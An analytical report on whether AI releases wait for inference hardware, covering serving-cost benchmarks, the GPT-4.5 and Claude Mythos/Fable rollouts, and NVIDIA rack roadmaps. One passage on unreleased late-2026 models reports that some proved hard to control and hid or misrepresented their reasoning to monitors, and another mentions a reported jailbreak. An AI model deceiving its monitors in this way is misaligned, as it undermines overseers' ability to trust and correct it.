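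Tuning accounts for much of the variation. In the table, the older B200 handles more V4-Pro tokens at a speed of 110 per second than the newer B300 does at 90. Results for the same system also differ. The GB300 rack handled about 20,200 V4-Pro tokens per second per chip at 155 tokens per second per user, but another SemiAnalysis comparison lists it at 6,914 per chip at 159 per user, behind a B200 server.

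Software for a new model can improve very quickly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold gain in 26 days. The result for Kimi K3 has also shifted. In the August ranking, tokens from the GB300 rack are 20% cheaper than tokens from B300 servers at 50 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, they are 74% cheaper at 76 tokens per second, at $0.036 per million against $0.14.

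Serving Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second with vLLM costs more than three times as much per token on AMD's MI355X, which comes in eight-chip servers, as on the GB300 rack. With AMD's own software, the MI355X beats the rack on performance per dollar when a complete response takes 40 to 60 seconds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. A twofold or threefold difference between a server and a rack could therefore come from which hardware programmers chose to optimize for as easily as from the links between chips.

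SemiAnalysis also warns that some of its cost figures for systems with separate prefill and decode chips count only one of the two groups of chips, so comparing them with figures for systems that use the same chips for both jobs can be misleading.

### Gains from newer chips, memory and number formats

Manufacturers' headline comparisons usually combine several improvements. IT-Online reported that NVIDIA has advertised up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt and 35 times lower cost per token for the GB300 rack compared with the H100's generation of chips. The rack has a larger domain than the older servers, but it also has newer chips, more memory, 4-bit arithmetic and newer software.

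Measurements of Kimi K3 give a rough way to separate these gains. At about 147 tokens per second per user, a B200 server handled 1,700 tokens per second per chip and a GB200 rack handled 3,100. The GB300 rack handled 10,183, according to another comparison by SemiAnalysis. Moving from server to rack therefore raised throughput per chip by a factor of 1.8, and moving to a newer rack of the same size raised it by a further factor of 3.3.

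The GB300 improves on the GB200 only in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, each by 50%, but it can increase throughput by more than 50%. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, which tested V4-Pro with 8,000-token prompts, the GB300 rack handled 1.2 times as many tokens per chip as the GB200 rack at 16 tokens per second per user, and 2.83 times as many at 27. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to spare memory, which allowed larger prefill batches and kept a wider group of decode chips busy.

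At the speeds where serving costs least, both racks used only eight decode chips per copy of the model, so the operator was running a 72-chip domain as a collection of eight-chip ones.

Lower precision makes serving cheaper and faster even on the same hardware. In Erdil's calculations for Llama 3 70B on H100s, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit weights lowers the cost per million tokens from 70 cents to 37 and raises the speed from 83 tokens per second to 99. With 4-bit weights, the cost falls to 23 cents and the speed rises to 122 tokens per second. The benefit is greatest when the smaller weights let a model fit inside a single chip or server.

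At 107 tokens per second per user, the GB300 rack handled 169 times as many of Kimi K3's tokens per chip as the H200 did, according to SemiAnalysis. This is the most extreme result, but it is weak evidence about domains because nobody had written the code that older chips need to run this model quickly, including a layout that spreads each layer over 32 chips. SemiAnalysis considers the missing code a greater obstacle than the hardware, and notes that the H200's generation served DeepSeek-R1 well for years because engineers kept working on it.

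Google's chips have the largest domains, but the first independent tests of the chips did not use those large domains. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Google's Ironwood with NVIDIA's servers on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, at 8-bit precision with 8,000-token prompts. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 18 cents on Ironwood, 22 cents on the B200 and 28 cents on the B300.

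Ironwood's advantage came mainly from its lower hourly cost. At 20 tokens per second, it handled only 5% more tokens per chip than the B200 but 50% more per dollar, and users waited longer for the first token. The model would fit in a single server of any of the three chips, so the test doesn't show what a domain of thousands of chips can do. Ibarra and colleagues expect such domains to help once Google's public software can run prefill and decode on separate chips. Until then, they estimate that the GB300 rack is about 30% ahead on performance per dollar at medium response times.

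### Extrapolating to ten trillion parameters

Most public tests use models with 0.4 to 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For larger models, the penalty for serving on a smaller domain has to be calculated or guessed.

The 10-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need at least four B200 servers for its 5 TB of weights. The table compares a GB200 rack with a pipeline of nine B200 servers, which also has 72 chips. Its figures come from the two equations for a decode step and assume 12,000-token conversations, one token per pass and rent of $2 per chip per hour. The smaller cache is the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

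| System | Cache per token | Conversations at once | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 70 KB | 10,000 | 43 | 9 cents |
| Nine B200 servers | 70 KB | 10,000 | 11 | 37 cents |
| GB200 rack | 0.89 KB | 10,000 | 113 | 4 cents |
| Nine B200 servers | 0.89 KB | 10,000 | 13 | 31 cents |
| Nine B200 servers | 0.89 KB | 90,000 | 13 | 4 cents |

With the larger cache, the servers cost four times as much as the rack and run at a quarter of its speed. With the smaller cache, they match the rack's cost only with nine times as many users and at about a ninth of the speed. Generating 1.8 tokens per pass would raise the 13 tokens per second to 23, about what DeepSeek's users received in 2025.

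These figures leave out network delays, and spreading each layer's experts over several servers would raise the servers' speed.

For the narrower gap between smaller and larger racks, Nesov guessed that a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits, would run "maybe 2x worse" on a GB200 rack or Amazon's Trainium 2 than on a GB300 rack or Google's Ironwood. He had no measurements, but the equations give a similar answer for NVIDIA's racks. The weights would take up 10 TB, leaving room for about 4,000 conversations on a GB200 rack and 12,000 on a GB300 rack. With memory full, the GB300 rack would produce twice as many tokens per second in total, but each user would get 29 tokens per second instead of 43. At the same speed per user, the advantage would disappear because the two racks have the same memory bandwidth.

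A direct test would serve a model of this size on B200 servers and on a GB200 rack, with the same weights, number format and software team. The B200 servers would run the model both as a pipeline and with each layer's experts spread across servers. The test would measure cost at 20, 40 and 80 tokens per second per user, with short and long conversations, and count all the chips used for prefill and decode.

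The testers wouldn't need a trained model, because random weights take just as long to read and multiply, provided that the testers set the load on each expert and the success rate of guessed tokens to match a real model. If the servers could deliver 40 tokens per second at two or three times the rack's cost, a developer without racks could still release such a model at a higher price. If the cost rose tenfold before the servers reached that speed, Nesov's ceilings would be a good guide to what developers can sell.

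## Whether past releases waited for hardware

Benchmarks can measure how much more a large model costs to serve on small domains, but not how a developer will respond to the extra cost. The best evidence of that is what companies did when they had a new model and too few chips. OpenAI described such a shortage twice in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its strongest model for two months while officials in Washington doubted that the company had enough computing power.

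### What would count as a hardware gate

A hardware shortage can affect a release in four ways. The developer may build a smaller model than it would like, delay a finished model, charge a higher price, or limit who can use the model and how much. Only a delay is a hardware gate in the strict sense, because in the other cases the public still gets a new model on schedule.

The clearest evidence that a release waited for hardware would be a developer saying that a finished model was waiting for particular machines, then releasing it unchanged soon after those machines came into service. If the developer also added safeguards or trained the model further during the wait, the dates alone can't show which reason mattered. Companies' explanations also need some caution, because companies have a reason to blame a chip shortage when raising money for data centres and to deny one when accused of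 running short.

The kind of hardware shortage also matters. A developer may have too few chips in total, or it may have plenty of chips in domains too small for its largest model. Nesov's argument is about domain size. A developer with too few chips in total has to ration all its products, including small models, and more servers of the old type would fix the shortage. When a chief executive complains only of too few chips, either shortage could be the cause.

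### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model" in a post quoted by TechPowerUp, and added that the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI had planned to release the model to Plus and Pro subscribers on the same day, according to TechSpot (2025), but only Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, got it at launch. Altman said Plus subscribers, who pay $20, would get it the following week, after OpenAI had added tens of thousands of GPUs.

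Developers could buy access through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models. Access cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*. The input price was 30 times that of the older GPT-4o.

The shortage therefore delayed the model by about a week for one group of customers. Altman didn't say what kind of chips were coming, but cloud companies were only just starting to offer GB200 racks, so OpenAI was probably serving GPT-4.5 mostly on eight-chip servers. If so, the release supports Pope's view, because OpenAI sold the model even though it was very large for its hardware.

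The price is harder to interpret. If Nesov's guess is right and the model had 7.2 trillion parameters, with 0.9 trillion active, each token would take about 1.8 trillion operations. At an H100's full 8-bit speed and a rent of $2 an hour, the arithmetic for a million tokens would cost about 50 cents. Real costs would be much higher, especially if few people used the model and batches were small. But even a fortyfold increase, as with the smallest batch in the earlier GB200 example, would bring the cost to only $20 per million tokens, far below the $150 OpenAI charged. The rest may have covered idle machines and development costs, or OpenAI may have set the price high to ration access.

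In April 2025, soon after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer API in July, because the newer model performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost and with less delay.

GPT-4.5 had also been a modest advance for its price. According to the headline of *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), its abilities already lagged those of competitors. Altman warned at the launch that it was not a reasoning model and would not "crush benchmarks". This fits Nesov's point that a model too big for its hardware is slow to improve through reinforcement learning, the method that produces reasoning models. But OpenAI never gave this as the reason, and it had other uses for its chips.

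GPT-4.5 is evidence for both sides. Small domains did not stop OpenAI from releasing it, but within two months the company decided that the model was not worth its cost in the API.

### The better models of August 2025

Altman went further six months later, shortly after the release of GPT-5, saying that OpenAI had better models but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". The quotation comes from Fortune (2025), which drew on a Verge reporter's account of his remarks.

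Taken literally, this means OpenAI had finished models better than the one it was selling and withheld them only because it lacked hardware. But Altman did not name the models, give their sizes, or say what hardware would allow their release, so nobody outside the company can check whether a later OpenAI model was one of them or whether it came out when new racks did.

His words also fit more than one kind of capacity shortage. A model with many more parameters would need larger domains to run at a good speed. A model of ordinary size that reasons for longer would just need more chips. If it wrote 20,000 tokens for each answer instead of 2,000, the same machines could serve only about a tenth as many requests.

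The number of users also mattered. In the same remarks, Altman described ChatGPT as the fifth-biggest website in the world and said he was planning for billions of daily users. OpenAI might still have had enough capacity to sell a better model to a small group at a high price, as it had done with GPT-4.5 in February. Since it did not sell one, something besides capacity may have held the models back. They may have been unfinished, or not enough of an improvement over GPT-5 to justify the price.

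Altman had a strong interest in describing the problem as a shortage of data centres, because he was asking investors to pay for them. He told the same audience to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on construction. He said that without $300 billion of data centres, "we just keep disappointing our customers" (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). Axios also reported that OpenAI was using a growing share of its capacity to answer queries rather than train models, which suggests that the shortage was real.

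The remark may be better evidence that limited hardware leads companies to build smaller models. Nesov inferred that OpenAI had sized GPT-5 for eight-chip servers because it did not yet have enough racks for a larger flagship. A company that already had better models but needed one it could serve to hundreds of millions of people would have had good reason to do this. If he is right, the hardware reduced GPT-5's size rather than delaying its release.

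### Claude Mythos and its first users

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-documented case of a leading company holding back a finished model. The public learned of it in March 2026 from a leak. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post in an unsecured data store named the model and called its cybersecurity risks unprecedented. Anthropic was already testing the model with a few customers.

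In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 organisations had access by mid-April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and Anthropic said the model's ability to attack computer systems made a wider release too dangerous. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model on general sale.

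At a May event with the head of JPMorgan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model had found roughly 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, whereas Mythos had found almost 300 there and perhaps tens of thousands elsewhere, most of them still unfixed. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his guess that other American companies were one to three months behind and Chinese ones perhaps six to twelve. Defenders had about that long to repair their software. On this account, a temporary restriction would have made sense even if Anthropic had unlimited chips.

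Danger alone does not explain the decision. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which did almost as well as Mythos when the British government tested whether models could carry out a complete cyberattack. OpenAI still sold the model but limited unrestricted use of its cyber abilities to vetted customers. Anthropic could have done something similar in April if it had had suitable safeguards ready and enough chips.

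### The dispute over computing power

At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it, and the White House objected. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. They feared that more users would slow the government's own work with Mythos, and they also worried about misuse.

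The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic was considering a new funding round, partly to pay for enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale.

"Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson was answering a question about 70 more organisations, and Anthropic may well have had enough compute for them but not for the general public.

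If 120 organisations each ran 100 software agents at once on the 10-trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 120,000 tokens in each conversation, they would fill about 12 GB200 racks. Ten million ordinary users with conversations of the same length would need about 500 racks, assuming as before that one in twenty is waiting for output at any moment. A company could easily spare 12 racks and still struggle to find 500, so serving a few dozen partners is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic could have served everyone in April.

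Anthropic probably had suitable domains, though perhaps not enough of them. It has never published the size of its largest Claude model, but under Nesov's revised assumptions in the earlier illustration, the model would have about 7 trillion parameters at a sparsity of 8. At 4 bits each, its weights would take up 3.5 TB, about half the memory of an Amazon Trainium 2 UltraServer. At a sparsity of 30, the weights would take up 9.5 TB, which still fits on one GB200 rack. Neither version would have had to wait for the next generation of hardware.

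Amodei acknowledged in June that demand had exceeded supply. Anthropic had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), but its revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would multiply it about eightyfold in a year. Amodei argued that buying chips for that much growth would have been irrational, and that a company with enough demand could always get more, though it "might just take a month or two."

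The public waited about that long for a version of Mythos, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that Anthropic used the two months to find chips as well as to build safeguards.

### The general release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 to partners who already had access to the preview. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but Fable passes risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

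Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable then because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

The paired release is the best available test of that explanation. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so they need much the same hardware for each token, and they have the same price. Yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anybody and restricted Mythos 5, the unguarded version, to vetted users, with no clear timeline for widening access. A chip shortage could explain a limit on the total use of both models, but not a restriction on only one of them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, mentions that some observers suspected the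 talk of danger was partly marketing. But Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to keep the restriction after June.

This evidence is weaker for April and May, when no guarded version existed. Anthropic may have been unable to serve the public then even if it had considered the model safe. But it launched Fable while it was short of chips, once it no longer had a safety reason to wait. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", 9to5Mac reported, and planned to include Fable in paid subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would pay per token until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. If Anthropic had been waiting for enough hardware, it probably would not have launched a model it expected to remove from subscriptions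 so soon.

The table covers the model's first months on sale. *Claude Fable 5 Subscription Access Ends July 7* (Noqta, 2026) gives the dates of the shutdown and return, and *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports the July decision. Prices are per million input and output tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Price | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview: selected partners | $25 / $125 | Cyber risk |
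| 9 June | Fable 5: API customers and paid subscribers; Mythos 5: vetted partners | $10 / $50 | New safeguards |
| 12 June | Fable 5: nobody | – | US export-control directive |
| 1 July | Fable 5: API customers and most paid subscribers, who could spend up to half their weekly limits on it | $10 / $50 | End of the directive |
| 20 July | Fable 5: included, up to the same limit, only in Max and premium Team plans; Pro and standard Team subscribers pay by the token | $10 / $50 | Competition, according to Willison |

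### What the prices reveal

The price fell by 60% between April and June (Quartz, 2026). When Anthropic announced the April price, people on LessWrong disagreed about it. One commenter thought it was not a real price and mainly encouraged partners to use a scarce model sparingly. Nesov thought it was a realistic commercial price, perhaps already slightly high, and expected it to be too high by late 2026, once better hardware was in service and OpenAI had a rival model.

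The price fell sooner than that. Moving a model from eight-chip servers to racks can halve the cost of a token at some speeds, according to the InferenceX measurements, so new hardware might account for much of the cut. But Mythos 5 was also an updated model, and Anthropic may have made it cheaper to run, or may have cut the price to attract more customers. The company hasn't published its serving costs, so we can't tell from the cut how much of the April price was due to hardware.

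Even the lower price was twice that of Opus 4.8. Penn argued that customers would still pay less for each completed task because the model was more capable. If so, they might accept a model that costs several times more per token, and small domains would be less of an obstacle to releasing it.

### A shutdown without a shortage

The longest interruption in Fable's first months was caused by export-control rules, not serving capacity. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to take the model offline under those rules. It returned on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the order. The 19-day interruption was well over twice as long as ChatGPT Plus subscribers were due to wait for GPT-4.5.

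Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of the computing power it uses for inference, seems to have played a part. It apparently reported a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. This is close to the reporting role that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers, but Amazon did not have to refuse Anthropic any chips. The government stopped the service by giving Anthropic an order.

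### Rationing after the release

Limited capacity most clearly affected who could use Fable as part of a subscription. Anthropic planned to end this access on 22 June, then moved the date to 7 July after the shutdown and later to 19 July. Noqta reported that, according to the company, demand for the model exceeded the available computing power.

Then Anthropic changed its mind for its most expensive plans. From 20 July, subscribers to Max and premium Team plans could keep using Fable for up to half their weekly limits. Pro and standard Team subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and had to pay by the token afterwards.

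Willison attributed the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps from Kimi K3. Customers had little reason to pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that left out Anthropic's best model. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free the chips. If it did, the capacity "available" in early July depended partly on how Anthropic divided its chips between training and customers, and a rival's release was enough to change that division. Anthropic may also have accepted slower service or a lower profit.

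Some limits remained for months after the launch. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* still lists Fable as unavailable on the free plan and billed by the token on Pro, and the same terms apply to the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. On Max plans, Fable models also use up the weekly limit faster than other Claude models. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to restore Fable to subscriptions as quickly as it could. The company may still be short of chips, or it may have found that the limits lead people to buy more expensive plans.

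Either way, the limits apply to how much the model is used, not to the model itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Fable 5 through their cloud services, according to Noqta. These companies own different mixes of chips, with domains of very different sizes, so the model probably doesn't depend on one type of machine.

### The models unreleased in November 2026

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough for the public and that many employees no longer believed it could be done. The models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading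 versions of it for the people monitoring them.

People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

None of the reasons Mills reports involves chips. This is only moderate evidence that hardware played no part, because the sources came forward to talk about safety and may have known little about serving costs. The companies' replies are stronger evidence, because a chip shortage would have been a less embarrassing explanation than a model nobody could control. Altman had readily cited a shortage in 2025, but this time an OpenAI spokesperson instead pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back "even when it costs us".

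The models may still be expensive to serve. Neither company has published their sizes. If either company releases one of the models, it may have to ration it, as Anthropic rationed Fable. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through specific products, for example in science and mathematics. Such products might need far less serving hardware than a model open to everyone.

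Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more time for security work. That delay came before there was a model to serve, so more inference hardware would not have shortened it.

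## How firm the chip timetable is and who can get around a delay

Companies short of hardware have so far mostly rationed new models instead of holding them back. But Nesov's largest ceilings are for later years and depend on NVIDIA delivering much bigger racks on schedule. The first of those racks reached customers in autumn 2026, but the next new design has reportedly been delayed by more than a year. The effect of such a delay depends partly on how many developers can use another company's chips.

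### The roadmaps in December 2026

NVIDIA's newest system is the Rubin NVL72, sold as Vera Rubin. It keeps the GB200's basic rack design, which NVIDIA calls Oberon. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), each of the rack's 72 chips has 288 GB of HBM, the same as in the GB300, for a total of about 21 TB.

In March 2025 NVIDIA advertised a memory speed of 13 TB per second for each chip. It later raised the target to 22 TB per second to catch up with AMD, and asked memory makers for parts well above the industry standard. Chu and colleagues expected the chips in the first racks to reach about 20 TB per second.

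In Nesov's formula, raising memory bandwidth from 13 TB per second to 20 or 22 doubles the size of model the rack can serve. At 13 TB per second, a rack takes 22 milliseconds to read its memory, which allows a pipeline of two racks and a model of about 41 trillion parameters. At 20 or 22 TB per second, it takes 13 or 14 milliseconds, which allows four racks and 83 trillion parameters. Hardware can therefore turn out better than its roadmap as well as worse.

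The table lists the main current and planned domains. Figures marked "est." are estimates.

| Scale-up domain | Chips | HBM (TB) | Status or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood, smaller pod | 256 | 53 | On sale |
| Google Ironwood, full pod | 9,216 | 1,900 | On sale |
| Amazon Trainium 3 UltraServer | 144 | 21 | On sale |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 21 | Shipping since autumn 2026 |
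| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 | Planned for late 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 | 28 (est.) | 2027 |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144, original Rubin Ultra chip | 144 | 110 (est.) | Planned for 2027, chip reportedly cancelled |
| NVIDIA Kyber NVL144, smaller Rubin Ultra chip | 144 | 55 (est.) | Reportedly 2028 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 220 (est.) | Test volumes, probably late |
| NVIDIA Feynman | 72 to 1,152 | – | 2028 |

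The estimate of 110 TB comes from Nesov's ceiling of 442 trillion parameters for four Kyber racks. NVIDIA has since reportedly halved the size of the Rubin Ultra chip, and the other estimates assume that its memory halved too.

### What the numbers in NVIDIA's names count

NVIDIA builds each Rubin chip from two large pieces of silicon, called dies, inside one package. In 2025 it began counting dies instead of packages in its rack names. It went back to counting packages in late December, just before launching Rubin, according to Chu and colleagues. As a result, the same name can refer to two very different machines.

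| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Rubin rack: 72 packages with 2 dies each | Kyber rack: 144 packages |
| NVL576 | Kyber rack: 144 packages with 4 dies each | Eight Oberon racks of 72 packages each |

In *Kyber Rack* (2026), heise gave the older meaning of NVL576 and doubted that NVIDIA would keep the name. An older forecast that "NVL144" would arrive in 2026 was right, because that name then referred to the rack now called the Rubin NVL72.

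### The circuit board in the Kyber rack

NVIDIA's current racks connect their chips with copper cables. Copper carries very fast signals only over short distances, so connecting more chips this way means packing them more tightly. The Kyber rack does this by standing the compute blades upright, "like books on a shelf" in NVIDIA's description, with the switches behind them. Each blade holds four Rubin Ultra chips, according to Patel and colleagues, and the rack has 36 blades.

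A rigid circuit board called the midplane sits between the blades and the switches and carries every link between chips, replacing the more than 20,000 cables that would otherwise be needed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, made by laminating three 26-layer sections. Its copper lines are no more than 25 micrometres apart.

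Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, held up the board on stage in March 2026. On 5 July, SemiAnalysis reported in a series of posts on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, because the midplane was still too hard to manufacture.

NVIDIA had prepared a stopgap called NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links. It would have given customers a 144-chip domain without the new board. NVIDIA dropped it after cloud companies objected to what SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, called its "odd design and heavy operational burden".

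The remaining option for Rubin Ultra was the NVL576, which joins eight racks with optical links. It depends on switches with co-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light right beside the switch chip. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect these switches to be ready for mass production before the Feynman generation. An earlier design for eight GB200 racks used separate plug-in optical parts, and Patel and colleagues say the cost of those parts made the system uneconomic.

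A week before the Kyber report, NVIDIA had also reportedly replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra with a two-die version that performs about half as well. SemiAnalysis expected NVIDIA to compensate by selling many more 72-chip racks, according to 龙's Chinese account of the posts, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*.

### What NVIDIA has said since

"Our roadmap is intact," an NVIDIA representative told Tom's Hardware the day after the posts. The company did not answer follow-up questions, so it was unclear whether this meant the original roadmap or one it had already revised. Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that suppliers in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to affect NVIDIA's chip roadmap or its dominance. They were talking about NVIDIA's business, which can do well without a larger domain.

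*Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huang made that promise on 15 July but did not address the rumours about Kyber. Huang resigned in November over personal conduct. In NVIDIA's results that month, interim chief executive Colette Kress said "our roadmap is on track". *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) says the company still plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

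Those dates don't contradict SemiAnalysis, because NVIDIA had always planned to sell Rubin Ultra in the ordinary 72-chip rack as well as in Kyber. The company could meet both dates without shipping any Kyber racks in 2027.

The press reports are all based on the same posts, so having many of them adds little evidence. But SemiAnalysis gave a specific technical reason for the delay and named a cancelled product, while NVIDIA responded only in general terms. The delay is more likely real than not, though it could be shorter than a year.

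NVIDIA's recent record suggests that the date of a new chip is firmer than the date of a new way to connect it, though three cases are not many. The GB200 needed a new kind of rack and reached customers late. Rubin reused that rack and arrived in the planned year. Large cloud companies had Rubin in production in about a month, half the time they needed for the GB200's generation, according to Kerravala. NVIDIA had also removed the cables inside the compute trays, a major cause of assembly failures, which cut the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. Kyber is another new rack, which makes a delay more plausible.

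### What a late Kyber does to the 2028 ceiling

Nesov's forecast of 442 trillion parameters for 2028 assumed four Kyber racks with the four-die chip. With Kyber late, NVIDIA's customers would have the 72-chip Rubin Ultra rack instead, which has half as many chips and probably half as much memory per chip. If each chip's memory bandwidth also halves, reading a rack's memory takes as long as before, so the pipeline can still be four racks long. The parameter ceiling would then fall by three quarters, to about 110 trillion.

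Nesov originally forecast that a model sized to 2028 training budgets would have 240 trillion parameters, well below the hardware ceiling on model size. With the delay, that ceiling would be below 120 trillion, so hardware would again limit the largest models, as Nesov thinks it did in 2024.

The answer changes under his revised budgets. He now assumes a quarter of the computing he first expected for 2027. Cutting the 2028 budget to a quarter as well gives 5 × 10²⁷ operations. With his revised ratio of text to parameters, the formula gives about 80 trillion parameters at a sparsity of 30, or 30 trillion at a sparsity of 8. A shortage of training text would raise these figures somewhat. Both sizes fit under the lower ceiling, and even the ordinary Rubin rack could serve them. The delay therefore affects model size only if training budgets grow much faster than Nesov now expects.

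Even then, a developer could accept slower service. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, a pipeline of nine or ten of the smaller Rubin Ultra racks could serve a model with at least 250 trillion parameters. That is enough for the original 240-trillion-parameter model, before counting network delays.

The forecast for 2029 is at greater risk. Nesov's ceiling of 1,700 trillion parameters depends on a domain of eight Feynman racks. NVIDIA's planned system of that size, the NVL1152, would join eight Kyber racks with optical links, so it needs both of the parts now causing problems. Patel and colleagues, writing before the reported delay, already thought this part of the roadmap was "highly likely to shift". With only one rack per domain, the ceiling would drop to about 210 trillion parameters, a third of the size Nesov originally expected training to call for.

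### How many racks, and how soon

A system that ships on time may still be scarce. In November, the Japanese bank Nomura estimated that NVIDIA's 72-chip racks would number 60,000 in 2026 and 75,000 in 2027, up from 66,000 for 2027 but down from 62,000 for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Production problems had pushed some deliveries from late 2026 into early 2027, but the estimated total for the two years rose.

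Most of the 2026 racks cannot be Rubin racks. Nomura expects 1.63 million Rubin chips that year, 19% fewer than it previously forecast. If each unit in that count is one package, the chips would fill at most about 22,600 racks, and the rest of the 60,000 would have to use the older Blackwell chips. Some Rubin chips will also go into eight-chip servers, which NVIDIA still sells.

The lower estimate and NVIDIA's account of Rubin as its fastest launch ever can both be true, because a launch can break the company's record and still fall short of what analysts expected. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter.

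The chips in a Rubin rack draw 130 to 166 kilowatts, depending on the power setting, so a whole rack might need around 200 kilowatts. At that rate, the 1.4 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI needed for inference in September 2025 would power about 7,000 racks. The 2026 supply of 22,600 racks could therefore equip roughly three services of that size if developers used every rack for inference. In practice, many buyers will share the racks and use some for training.

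By November, racks were shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That seems much quicker than the six to nine months Nesov allows for this stage. If developers then need his usual 12 to 18 months to build up a fleet, they will have large numbers of Rubin racks between late 2027 and spring 2028. Nesov's 2027 ceiling would then apply only at the very end of the year or slightly later.

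Because of the same wait, the Kyber delay lasts longer for users than for NVIDIA. If the racks first ship in mid-2028, few developers will have enough of them to serve a mass-market flagship model before the second half of 2029. Feynman may also be shipping by then, and some buyers may skip the Rubin Ultra Kyber racks.

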